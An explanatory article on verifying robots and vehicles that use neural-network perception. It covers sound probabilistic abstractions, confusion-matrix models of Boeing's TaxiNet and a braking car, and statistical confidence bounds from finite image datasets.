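# Sound probabilistic abstractions for verifying robots and vehicles that rely on neural perception

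## What is being verified, and what does it mean for an abstraction to be sound?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof, usually by software, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to circuits, communication protocols and control programs, whose behaviour follows from written rules. Robots and vehicles that perceive their surroundings through a deep neural network are harder to verify, because nobody wrote the rules inside the network and the images it receives vary with the weather, the light and the objects beside the road. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) lists as obstacles the network's size, its lack of a formal specification, its sensitivity to slight changes in the surroundings, and the camera.

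One way around these obstacles is to replace the camera, the surroundings and the network with a small probabilistic model, and use it to compute how likely the robot is to stay safe. This probability holds for the real robot only if the model is a sound abstraction, meaning that it includes everything the real robot might do.

### A car that must brake

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a car driving towards a stationary obstacle. The car's state is its distance *d* to the obstacle and its speed *v*. A camera feeds images to an object detector, which outputs either "obstacle" or "no obstacle". If the output is "no obstacle", the car does not brake. Otherwise, the controller computes the time to collision, *d*/*v*, and a warning index that compares the remaining distance with the distance the car needs to brake. It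 then applies no braking, light braking or full braking, depending on whether neither, one or both of these values have fallen to their thresholds.

The cycle repeats at every time step, and four equations describe it. The notation comes from *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | Equation | On the braking car |
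|---|---|---|
| Sensing | oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ), with eₜ drawn from E | The camera turns the car's position and its surroundings into an image |
| Perception | ŝₜ = h(oₜ) | The network turns the image into "obstacle" or "no obstacle" |
| Control | uₜ = π(ŝₜ) | The braking rule turns that output into a braking command |
| Dynamics | sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ) | Distance falls by speed × time step, and speed falls by braking power × time step |

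(The braking rule also uses distance and speed, so for this car π takes sₜ as a second input.)

The environment distribution E is the probability distribution of everything outside the state that affects the image, such as light, weather and background. It enters only in the sensing equation. The four functions are deterministic, so all the randomness in the loop comes from eₜ. Drawing a new eₜ at each step is a simplification, because conditions such as fog persist from one frame to the next.

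For any state s, the camera and the network together have a detection probability

p(s) = Pr[ h(g(s, e)) = "obstacle" ], with e drawn from E.

This number depends on both the network and the environment. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues give the example of TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps to guide aircraft along taxiways. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, although only E differed between the two cases.

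### Why a proof about the network does not settle the matter

A robustness proof for the detector h might show that, for a given image, no pixel change below a certain size alters the output. It does not establish which images the car will encounter, what the controller will do with the outputs, or where the car will go as a result. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes open-loop methods, which verify input-output properties of a network, from closed-loop methods, which combine the network with the dynamics over many time steps. Showing that the car avoids collisions requires a closed-loop method, because collisions depend on the car's motion as well as the detector's output.

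Even a perfectly known error rate would not tell us whether the car is safe. Two detectors could each miss one frame in ten over the last hundred metres before an obstacle. If one misses only at long range, where the controller would not have braked anyway, while the other misses where braking has to begin, only the second detector's misses can delay braking. Errors also affect later inputs, because a late detection leaves the car closer and faster than it should be, and the next image is taken from that position.

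It is also hard to specify what the network should do. Nobody can define an obstacle's appearance in terms of pixels. An engineer can easily require the estimated distance to stay close to the true distance, but the true distance is not an input to the network. Mitra and colleagues point out that such a requirement is not an input-output property of the network, so tools that verify networks cannot check it.

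Bringing the true distance into the proof requires g, the map from the state to the image, which no one has for a real camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, state that such a sensor has no closed-form description. In their braking benchmark, the state is again two numbers, while a colour frame of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072. The surroundings determine everything in the frame that distance and speed do not. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give the same reason for leaving raw images out of their model. They treat the camera and network as one black box and record only how often each output occurs in each state.

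### Chance, open choices and uncertain probabilities

Without the images, the system is small and moves at random between states. Its simplest model is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, an initial state and, for each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state. For the braking car, one state might represent a range of distances at a given speed, such as "30 to 35 metres away at 10 metres per second". If the detection probability in that state is 0.8 (an invented figure, like the others in this example) and the controller brakes on detection, the car moves to a state with a lower speed with probability 0.8 and to one with the same speed with probability 0.2.

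The car's next cell depends on where it is within its current one. At 10 metres per second, the car covers one metre in a 0.1-second time step, so a car at 34 metres stays in the same cell, whereas a car at 30.5 metres crosses into the next. The model does not record the car's position within the cell, and the analyst has no good reason to attach a probability to either case. A Markov decision process (MDP) can include both cases without doing so. Each state has several actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. Here the actions are "stay in the cell" and "advance to the next". In the robotics examples in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021), actions usually stand for the robot's own moves. The braking car has a fixed controller, so its actions instead represent the detail lost by grouping positions into cells.

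The figure of 0.8 is also uncertain, because it comes from a finite number of images. The data might only support a detection probability between 0.72 and 0.86, and so a miss probability between 0.14 and 0.28. An interval MDP can represent this uncertainty. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) defines it as an MDP with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability instead of a single value. Any set of probabilities that falls within the bounds and adds up to one is allowed.

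A scheduler is the rule that resolves the open choices. In the general definition, it may depend on the whole history of the run and may be random. Papers also call it a strategy, a policy or an adversary, and some use two of these words for different roles. In the software tool *DARSY* (2026), a strategy makes the robot's decisions and an adversary selects the probabilities inside the intervals. Fixing both leaves an ordinary Markov chain, in which every event has exactly one probability. For a car with a fixed controller, verification takes the worst case over the remaining open choices.

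Some schedulers produce runs that no car could perform. For example, a scheduler that selects "advance" at every step moves a car with a speed of 10 metres per second across a five-metre cell in one step of a tenth of a second, as if it were travelling at 50 metres per second. The real car needs five steps to cross the cell, so it gets five images in which to detect the obstacle, while the car in the model gets only one.

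A safety property is a requirement that a run can only break at some definite moment, so that a finite stretch of the run is enough to prove the breach. For the braking car Cleaveland and colleagues use

□ (d > 5).

The box is an operator of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. It means "always" (other papers write G), so □ (d > 5) means that the distance to the obstacle is greater than five metres at every step of the run. The quantitative requirement P≥0.99 [ □ (d > 5) ] means that this holds with probability at least 0.99, whichever scheduler resolves the open choices. Checking it requires finding the minimum safety probability over all schedulers and all admissible probabilities, which equals one minus the maximum probability of ever coming within five metres. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, of which PRISM and Storm are the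 best known, compute this minimum.

### Why the minimum over a larger set is still a valid bound

An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and usually some extra ones, such as the car that leaps from cell to cell. A three-state example shows why such a model can yield a true statement about a real car even though it includes impossible behaviour.

Let the states be "approaching", "stopped" and "collided". At its last chance to brake, the real car stops with probability 0.95 and collides with probability 0.05. The analyst does not know these probabilities, but has a model in which the probability of stopping lies between 0.90 and 0.98. Each value in that interval describes a possible car, and the least safe one stops with probability 0.90. Because the real car is one of these possible cars, it stops with probability at least 0.90.

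If the abstraction also includes an open choice that never occurs on the road, under which the car stops with probability only 0.85, the minimum drops to 0.85. The bound is still true but less useful, because the conservatism, meaning the gap between the guaranteed and the true probability, has grown from 0.05 to 0.10. Leaving out real behaviours, however, can make a bound false. For example, an interval from 0.96 to 0.99 is narrower, but it excludes the real car's probability of 0.95, so the minimum of 0.96 is false.

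A low bound doesn't prove that the car is unsafe, either. If the requirement is 0.93 and the model returns a minimum of 0.90, the car may or may not meet it. The analyst could conclude that the car fails only if the maximum over the same set were below 0.93, and here it is 0.98.

Peper and colleagues define soundness by treating each run of the real system as the sequence of cells it passes through. The abstraction is sound if the real system's probability distribution over these sequences is one the model allows. The model's minimum probability for any property is then a lower bound on the true probability, provided that the model counts a run as safe only when it is safe in reality. A cell that stretches from four to eight metres must therefore count as unsafe under the five-metre rule. Cleaveland and colleagues define a "conservative system model" more loosely, requiring only that its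 minimum probability for the one property of interest not exceed the true probability. A model could meet this requirement by luck, if one cell is too optimistic and another is pessimistic enough to offset it. Their proof, however, relies on the model including the true detection probabilities in each cell.

### Three strengths of claim

How does anyone know that the real system is inside the model? The answer differs from one part of the loop to another.

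Inclusion can be proved for the controller and the dynamics. The analyst knows f and π, computes every cell that a car anywhere in the current cell could reach, and adds a transition to each to the model. This requires no data, and the result holds without a confidence level. Proof can also extend to the network. Akinwande and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds on the images, braking commands and resulting motion for whole cells of starting states at a time. However, the images come from a trained generator that stands in for the camera, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the two, so inclusion is proved only for a car that receives its images from the generator.

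Detection probabilities estimated from images allow a weaker claim, because any finite sample may be unrepresentative. Peper and colleagues call an abstraction statistically sound if it contains the real system with probability at least 1 − α over the random draw of the dataset. Scarbro and Mangal give a guarantee of the same form, with λ as the confidence that the true perception probabilities lie within the learned intervals. The confidence describes the procedure over repeated draws of the dataset. The intervals learned from any single dataset either contain the true probabilities or do not, and inspecting the intervals cannot show which.

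A third kind of claim depends on an unproved assumption. The detection probability changes as the car moves through a cell, but the images from that cell give only an average. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore widen each interval by the amount that a fitted curve rises or falls across the cell. Their theorem assumes that this amount is at least as large as the true variation. They report that the assumption largely held in their braking experiments and leave its theory to future work. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) obtains bounds that are valid throughout each cell, but it requires a known limit on how fast the probabilities can change between neighbouring states (a Lipschitz bound). It also requires the coordinates of the next state to be independent of one another given the present state.

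A 95% confidence level accounts only for unlucky samples, not for errors in such assumptions. If the fitted curve is too flat, collecting more images makes matters worse, because the intervals shrink around the average and exclude the edges of the cell with greater certainty. Statistical soundness also depends on an assumption, since the theorem of Peper and colleagues requires data from the environment distribution in which the car will drive.

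Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the general pattern as an implication: if the model has the property and the assumptions hold for this particular machine in this particular environment, then the machine has the property. Without the second condition, the guarantee applies only to the model. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that the papers often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. Most analyses of a braking car combine all three kinds of claim, with a proof for the dynamics, a confidence level for the detection rates and an assumption about what happens inside a cell, so the final figure depends on all three.

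### The nested guarantee

When the model comes from data, the result contains two probabilities, one inside the other. Peper and colleagues state it as

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs [ the run is safe ] ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The formula means that, with confidence 1 − α over the data, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. A dataset is good if the model built from it contains the real system. For a good dataset, the model's minimum safety probability is a true lower bound on the real system's, by the reasoning of the three-state example. Datasets are good with probability at least 1 − α, so the bound is true at least that often. The formula treats 1 − β as fixed in advance, but in practice the model checker computes the bound from the same data. More precisely, with probability at least 1 − α, the data lead to a bound that does not exceed the true safety probability.

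Take α = 0.05 and a computed bound of 0.99. The 0.95 confidence applies to the draw of the dataset and the 0.99 to the car's runs, so multiplying them does not give a 0.94 probability that the car is safe. Suppose that a hundred teams each collect their own images of the same car, which in truth avoids collision in only 60% of its runs. The guarantee permits about five of those teams to draw a misleadingly favorable dataset and report 0.99, and it gives no lower bound on the true probability of safety in those cases.

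The two probabilities also behave differently for deployed cars. The inner probability applies separately to each run, so at a safety probability of 0.99, about one run in a hundred is unsafe. The outer probability applies to the data collection, which happens once and underlies every later run. If the dataset is misleading, the resulting error affects the whole fleet, and more runs do not average it out.

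With the same data, an analyst can improve one figure only by worsening the other. A smaller α requires wider intervals, which admit more behaviours and so lower the minimum. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their case studies. Readers need both numbers, reported separately, to judge the result.

### Three families of approach

Watson and colleagues compare three families of methods for including perception in the proof. The first runs the network on labelled images, counts the outputs in each state and uses the frequencies, or intervals around them, as the model's probabilities. It doesn't examine the inside of the network, so the network can be any size, but the results depend on the data. The second analyses the network directly, together with a model of the sensor that supplies its input. That sensor model may be a trained image generator, as in the work of Akinwande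 and colleagues, or a complete geometric description of the scene. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, uses the geometric approach and divides a given 3D scene into regions within which the camera captures identical images. Direct analysis gives the strongest proofs, but it generally works only for networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model. The third family bounds the perception error, for example by requiring the estimated distance to be within two metres of the true one, and then uses established methods from control theory to prove the car safe for every error within the bound. It needs neither a model of images nor a table of probabilities. Watson and colleagues object that such a bound does not by itself quantify how safe the system is when the perception error exceeds it.

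## How can a camera and a neural network be replaced by a table of probabilities?

The counting approach took its current form in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a case study of aircraft taxiing. Boeing's TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses a colour picture taken on the aircraft to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line in metres) and the heading error (its angle to that line in degrees). A controller uses these estimates to keep the aircraft near the line.

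Păsăreanu and colleagues took the camera and the network out of the model and put a table in their place, an idea from their earlier work on generating controllers automatically. For every true state s and every estimate ŝ, the table holds the probability

P(ŝ | s) = Pr[ h(g(s, e)) = ŝ ], with e drawn from E.

The braking car's detection probability p(s) is the simplest case, because its detector has only two outputs. The analyst estimates P(ŝ | s) by counting the network's outputs on labelled images. These counts form a confusion matrix C, which developers routinely draw up to judge a classifier. It has a row for each true state and a column for each estimate. Dividing a count by its row total gives the estimated probability:

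P(ŝ | s) ≈ C(s, ŝ) / (sum of row s).

Building the table requires only black-box access to the network, and the table's size depends on the number of different outputs, not on the size of the network. A TaxiNet image has 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers, while the table that replaces the camera and network has 34 probabilities.

### The TaxiNet tables

TaxiNet's estimates are continuous, but a table has a finite number of rows. The analysis therefore divides position and heading into cells. Watson and colleagues list the cell boundaries in their follow-up study. Five position cells, each 3.2 metres wide, cover eight metres on either side of the centre line. Three heading cells, each about 23 degrees wide, cover 35 degrees to the left and right. An aircraft counts as centred if it is within 1.6 metres of the line and as straight if its heading is within about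 11.7 degrees of it.

Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images, which gave these counts for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

For an aircraft heading straight, the estimate is "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304 and "right" with probability 148/7,035 = 0.021. The same division gives 0.043, 0.957 and 0 for the second row, and 0.377, 0.107 and 0.516 for the third. A second table, with five rows and five columns, does the same for position.

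TaxiNet puts the heading in the correct cell in 69.99% of the images and the position in 62.39%. These figures sound worse than the network's average errors of 7.86 degrees and 1.185 metres, partly because of the cell boundaries. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres from the line and the estimate is 1.7 metres, the 20-centimetre difference counts as an error because the two values fall in different cells. An estimate three metres out can count as correct if it falls in the same cell as the true value.

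### Two steps to an error

The controller has three commands and chooses between them by a fixed rule:

| Estimated position | Heading estimated left | Heading estimated straight | Heading estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

In the model of the aircraft's motion, turning left or right from a straight heading moves the aircraft one cell in that direction and leaves it facing that way. A turn in the opposite direction then straightens it. If it goes straight while facing left or right, it moves one more cell in that direction. The aircraft reaches an error state if it turns further in the direction it already faces, which takes its heading past 35 degrees, or if it moves sideways out of an outermost cell, which takes it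 off the taxiway.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, so the correct command is to go straight. According to the position table, TaxiNet estimates the position as "centre" with probability 0.842, "right" with probability 0.148 and "left" with probability 0.010. The controller will turn right if the estimated position is "centre" and the estimated heading is "left", which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It will also turn right if the estimated position is "left" and the estimated heading is "left" or "straight", which adds 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.010. The aircraft therefore ends its first step in the right-hand cell, facing right, with probability 0.266.

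From there, a second right turn would take the aircraft past the heading limit. The position table for this cell gives "centre" with probability 0.339 and "left" with probability 0.001, and the heading estimate is "left" with probability 0.107. The controller turns right on the estimates "centre" and "left" with probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036. Cases in which it places the aircraft on the left add about 0.0005, for a total of 0.037. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0098, so about one run in a hundred breaks the heading limit at the second step in this way.

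The mirror-image path is much safer. An aircraft in the left-hand cell, facing left, turns further left with a probability of only about 0.00004. TaxiNet's overall accuracy of 70% doesn't show how its errors vary with heading or how they affect steering. It correctly identifies the heading in 95.7% of images where the aircraft is heading left, but in only 51.6% where it is heading right. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the camera's position may explain the difference. TaxiNet's most common heading error is to report "left" when the aircraft is heading straight, which makes the controller steer right, into the states where TaxiNet's heading estimates are least reliable.

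*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) had already set out the general rule behind this calculation for a car approaching a pedestrian. The probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of the probabilities of all the perception outputs that make the controller choose that move. Calculating this for every pair of states produces a Markov chain, which a probabilistic model checker can analyse. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a network from industry, a check that runs alongside it and a first attempt to account for the limited number of images.

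### What the model checker found

Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote the tables, the controller and the motion rules in the input language of PRISM and asked for two probabilities:

P=? [ F (|cross-track error| > 8 m) ] and P=? [ F (|heading error| > 35°) ].

F means "eventually", so the first is the probability of ever leaving the taxiway and the second is the probability of ever turning too far. Boeing proposed both limits. Beyond 35 degrees the aircraft would be difficult to manoeuvre.

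Every run starts on the centre line with a straight heading and lasts a fixed number of steps. Short runs are enough because a separate planner sets waypoints along the taxiway, and this controller only steers from one waypoint to the next. For runs of 30 steps, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway.

The aircraft cannot leave the taxiway in fewer than three control steps, and three steps are few enough to work out by hand. Over three steps, the published rules and tables give a 0.9% probability of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% probability of exceeding the heading limit. All of this risk comes from perception errors, because with perfect estimates the aircraft would stay in its starting cell forever.

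The risk grows with the horizon. Watson and colleagues reanalysed the system over 40 steps, using a single table for both position and heading. They required the aircraft to start centred and straight with probability at least 0.9 and assumed the worst case for the remaining probability. The probability of an error was 0.307. They advise treating such figures cautiously because the model is so coarse.

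The motion rules show that coarseness. The smallest turn moves the aircraft from the middle of one 3.2-metre cell to the middle of the next and changes its heading by a whole heading cell. Akinwande and colleagues also verify a taxiing aircraft, but with a different network, TinyTaxiNet, and a controller whose steering angle varies continuously with the two estimates, so that a small error leads to a small correction. The chain built from TaxiNet's tables is therefore better at comparing two versions of the system than at predicting how often either would leave a taxiway.

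### A check that rejects doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues made such a comparison. They added a run-time guard that examines each image's effect on the network and rejects the image if TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. They hoped TaxiNet would be more accurate on the images that passed.

The guard consists of rules about the values of individual neurons. A tool called Prophecy ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 images and recorded the neuron values in its last three hidden layers, along with whether each estimate was bad, meaning off by more than one metre or five degrees. It then fitted a decision tree to find combinations of neuron values that occurred only with bad estimates. One rule, made up of eight inequalities, matched 755 of the images, and TaxiNet's estimate was bad on all of them. The guard rejects any image that matches one of the more widely applicable rules. Unlike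 the table, the guard needs access to the network's internals, but checking the rules takes little time because the network computes those neuron values anyway.

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed, or 82.1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues then built new tables from the images that passed:

| | All images | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the correct cell | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading in the correct cell | 69.99% | 76% |
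| Average position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Leaves the taxiway within three steps | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Exceeds the heading limit within three steps | 1.7% | 0.8% |

(The last two rows again come from multiplying out the published tables and rules.)

A modest gain in accuracy thus cuts both error probabilities by more than half. The effect is large because the gain reduces the main cause of the breach in the worked example, an estimate of "left" for an aircraft that is heading right. The probability of that estimate drops from 0.107 to 0.048. Not every entry improves; the probability of correctly placing an aircraft in the right-hand cell falls slightly, from 0.658 to 0.628.

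A rejected image leaves the controller without an estimate, so the model also includes retries. Before each control step, the check passes with probability 0.821. If it fails, the camera takes another picture and a counter increases by one. A pass resets the counter and lets the step proceed with the new tables. After ten failures in a row the system aborts, which in practice would mean switching to a safe mode or alerting an operator. The probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in a hundred million, so in this model the guard rarely causes an abort.

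That figure is hard to believe because it depends on the ten pictures being independent. The aircraft does not move between readings in the model, and a second picture from the same spot in the same light will look much like the first, so if the first fails the check, the second probably will too. The pass rate also varies between states. In the published counts, it is 95% for aircraft heading left and 79% for those heading straight, but the model uses 82.1% for all of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that a separate rate for each state would be more precise. On a real taxiway, the check that lowers the error probabilities would probably cause many more aborts than it does in the model.

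### Tables that change with distance

TaxiNet's state already includes everything the tables depend on. But for a car approaching a pedestrian, a conventional confusion matrix omits an important variable, the distance to the pedestrian. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) proposed a separate matrix for each range of distances. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023) is a revised version of that paper.

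In their example, the car must stop in the cell just before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. At every step the car treats the detector's output as true and sets its speed accordingly. If it detects the pedestrian too late to stop in the right cell, it brakes as hard as it can. The Markov chain has the same form as before, except that the probabilities for each transition come from the matrix for the car's current distance.

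Badithela and colleagues ran a standard object detector, YOLOv3, on front-camera images from 85 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and built a separate matrix for every ten metres of distance up to 100 metres. At low speeds, the probability of meeting the requirements was about twice as high with these matrices as with a single one for all distances. Detectors do better on nearby objects, so a single matrix understates how often the car will detect a nearby pedestrian. The distance-dependent matrices also differ between detectors that have the same overall miss rate but miss at different ranges.

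Badithela and colleagues' second change was to add matrices that record, for each frame, whether there is any pedestrian in the given range and whether the detector found one. They did this because a car that stops for a group of pedestrians does not need to detect all of them. Within ten metres, YOLOv3 found 31 of 152 individual pedestrians, or 20%. Of the 81 frames with pedestrians but no other obstacle in that range, it correctly labelled 22, or 27%. Counting by frame also raised the calculated probability of meeting the requirements.

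Badithela and colleagues describe the higher probabilities as less conservative. The term doesn't fit, because the single matrix gives an average over whatever distances occur in the dataset rather than a lower bound on the car's safety. For a detector that fails at close range, that average would be too favourable, and splitting the matrix by distance would lower the calculated probability.

All the probabilities in this study are low, at around 20% for the slowest car. YOLOv3 used a single camera, was trained on a different dataset, and does no tracking. A real vehicle combines detections over successive frames, so missing a detection in one frame matters less. The scene, including the pedestrian, is also static. When Badithela and colleagues generated random matrices with different detection rates for pedestrians, the car met its requirements with probability close to one once that rate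 exceeded 99%.

However, the 2021 study by Badithela and colleagues found that tuning a detector to miss fewer pedestrians could make the car less likely to satisfy its requirements as a whole, because the detector may then report pedestrians who are not there, causing the car to stop when it should not.

### Why the result is an approximation

A confusion matrix describes the network's performance on the images used to compute it. To model the aircraft with it, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images for each state are drawn independently from the distribution of images the camera will capture in operation, and that this distribution doesn't change.

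The first assumption is hard to meet because the dataset has to cover rare states as well as common ones, and the rare ones are often the most dangerous. Boeing's dataset has 4,084 images from the centre cell but only 398 from the far-left cell, the last before the edge of the taxiway. Images from a moving vehicle are also seldom independent. The nuScenes frames come from 20-second scenes at two frames per second, so 40 successive frames show the same street in the same weather, and often the same pedestrian.

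Watson and colleagues point out that assuming a fixed distribution amounts to picking the lighting at random again at every step, in proportion to the bright and dark images in the dataset. Most of the 2,139 straight headings that TaxiNet misclassified as left came from dark images, so the researchers built a separate table for each lighting condition.

The TaxiNet model also treats the position and heading estimates as independent, in two ways. The heading probabilities don't depend on the aircraft's position, so they are the same at the edge of the taxiway as on the centre line. The worked example also multiplied 0.339 by 0.107, which assumes that a bad position estimate doesn't make a bad heading estimate more likely. Both estimates come from the same image, so glare or shadow could easily spoil them together. If so, the true probability of that breach is higher than 0.037. Watson and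 colleagues avoid both simplifications by using a joint table, but its 15 rows and 15 columns contain 225 probabilities, instead of 34, to estimate from the same number of images.

Even if all these assumptions held, the result would be an approximation and not a bound, because each probability in the table is a point estimate from a finite sample and the true value may be higher or lower. If TaxiNet's true probability of estimating "left" for an aircraft heading right were 0.12 instead of 0.107, the probability of the second wrong turn would be about 0.041 instead of 0.037, and the model would understate the risk. PRISM's calculation is exact for the chain it receives, but the chain is not a sound abstraction because it doesn't necessarily contain the real aircraft's behaviour. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates could be off by any amount. They also computed confidence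 intervals, but only for three control steps.

The motion rules have the same weakness, because they give each cell and command exactly one successor, wherever in the cell the aircraft is.

The zero in the heading table is the clearest case. In the model, TaxiNet can never estimate "right" for an aircraft heading left, and the evidence is that it did not do so in 2,101 images.

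## How much can be claimed from a finite set of labelled images?

An error with zero probability never happens in any run of the model. The error missing from the TaxiNet data is dangerous because an estimate of "right" for an aircraft heading left can make the controller turn it further left, past the heading limit. In the published tables, that turn has a probability of about 0.00004 from the left-hand cell. If TaxiNet made the missing error once in a thousand images, the turn's probability would be about 0.0007, more than fifteen times higher. But at that rate, about one dataset in eight would contain no example of the error (0.999²¹⁰¹ ≈ 0.12). Cleaveland and colleagues warn that a model fitted without allowing for such sampling error can lead an analyst to judge an unsafe system safe.

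### An interval for one entry

Suppose that a state has n labelled images and that the network gives a certain output on k of them. If the images are independent draws, k has a binomial distribution with an unknown probability p. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, contains the values of p that would not make the observed count too surprising. Its upper end U is the value of p at which a count of k or fewer has probability α/2. Its lower end L is the value at which a count of k or more has probability α/2. In closed form,

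L = B(α/2; k, n − k + 1) and U = B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k).

Here B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, the value that a draw falls below with probability q. L is 0 when k = 0, and U is 1 when k = n.

The interval contains the true p with probability at least 1 − α, for every p and every n. Its upper end U lies below p only when the count is so low that, under p, a count that low or lower has probability less than α/2. Let c be the highest such count. The interval falls below p exactly when the count is c or less, which has probability less than α/2. By the same argument, the interval falls above p with probability less than α/2, so it misses p with probability less than α. Because counts are whole numbers, the probabilities jump from one count to the next, and the true coverage is usually above 1 − α.

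Some popular intervals do not guarantee their stated coverage for every true probability p. The textbook formula, k/n ± 1.96 standard errors, shrinks to the single point 0 when k = 0. The Wilson interval reaches its stated coverage only on average over p. Scarbro and Mangal chose Clopper–Pearson over Wilson because the coverage of Wilson intervals can fall below the stated level when p is near 0 or 1, where the probabilities of rare errors lie.

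For an error with no examples, the calculation needs no Beta tables. The probability of seeing none in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α/2 gives

U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) = 1 − 0.025^(1/2101) ≈ 0.0018.

The 2,101 images are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about one in 570. When the aircraft was heading right, TaxiNet estimated "left" on 211 of 1,972 images, which gives a point estimate of 0.107 for the rate of this error, with a 95% interval from 0.094 to 0.121.

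### Confidence in the whole table

A safety calculation uses all the entries together, so its result is a guaranteed bound only if every interval contains its entry's true value. TaxiNet's two tables have 34 entries. With a separate 95% interval for each, one or two intervals could miss the true value in a typical dataset.

The usual remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If there are m intervals and each has a miss probability of at most α/m, then

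Pr[at least one interval misses] ≤ m × α/m = α.

This holds even if the misses are related, as they are in a confusion matrix. The entries in a row come from the same images, so if the count in one column is too high, counts elsewhere in that row are too low.

With m = 34 and α = 0.05, each interval may miss with probability 0.00147. The upper bound for the unseen heading error rises from 0.0018 to 1 − (0.00147/2)^(1/2101) ≈ 0.0034. For an unseen error the bound is roughly ln(2m/α)/n, so it grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries:

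| Intervals that must all hold | Upper bound for 0 errors in 2,101 images | Interval for 211 errors in 1,972 images | Images per state for a width of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0018 | 0.094 to 0.121 | about 400 |
| 34 | 0.0034 | 0.086 to 0.131 | about 1,030 |
| 225 | 0.0043 | 0.083 to 0.135 | about 1,380 |
| 10,000 | 0.0061 | 0.078 to 0.142 | about 2,090 |

(All figures are for 95% confidence in the whole set of intervals.)

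A finer table loosens the bounds mainly because it leaves fewer images for each row. The joint table for position and heading has 225 entries in 15 rows, with an average of 741 images per row. If an error never occurs in 741 images, the upper bound on its probability is 0.012, almost three times the bound for 2,101 images.

### How many images does a state need?

The last column of the table gives the answer for a target width of 0.1. In *What Are the Odds?* (2024), Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft prove that, for a given number of images, the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when half the images produce the output in question. An analyst who collects enough images for that case will reach the target width whatever outputs the network produces. Halving the width takes about four times as many images.

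Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a simpler formula for the number of images:

n = 2 ln(2m/α) / w²,

where w is the full width of the interval. It asks for 1,444 images for 34 intervals of width 0.1, against about 1,030 with Clopper–Pearson.

In the sparsely covered far-left cell, TaxiNet placed the aircraft in the centre on 152 of the 398 images. With the correction for 34 entries, the interval for that error rate runs from 0.31 to 0.46. More images taken at random would mostly show an aircraft near the centre line, so narrowing the interval requires deliberately collecting images from this cell.

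An interval width of 0.1 is also of little use for an error that must be very rare. With 34 intervals, showing that an error has a probability below one in a thousand takes about 7,200 images from that state, with the error occurring on none of them. Showing that the probability is below one in a million takes about 7.2 million such images.

### Errors that never appeared

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound stays above zero however many images the analyst collects, so counting alone can never remove an error from the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common workaround, which assumes that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum were 0.01, the chance of missing a possible heading error in all 2,101 images would be less than one in a billion. If it were 0.001, the chance would be one in eight. A network's errors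 have no obvious minimum probability, since the glare or tyre marks that cause one may be arbitrarily rare.

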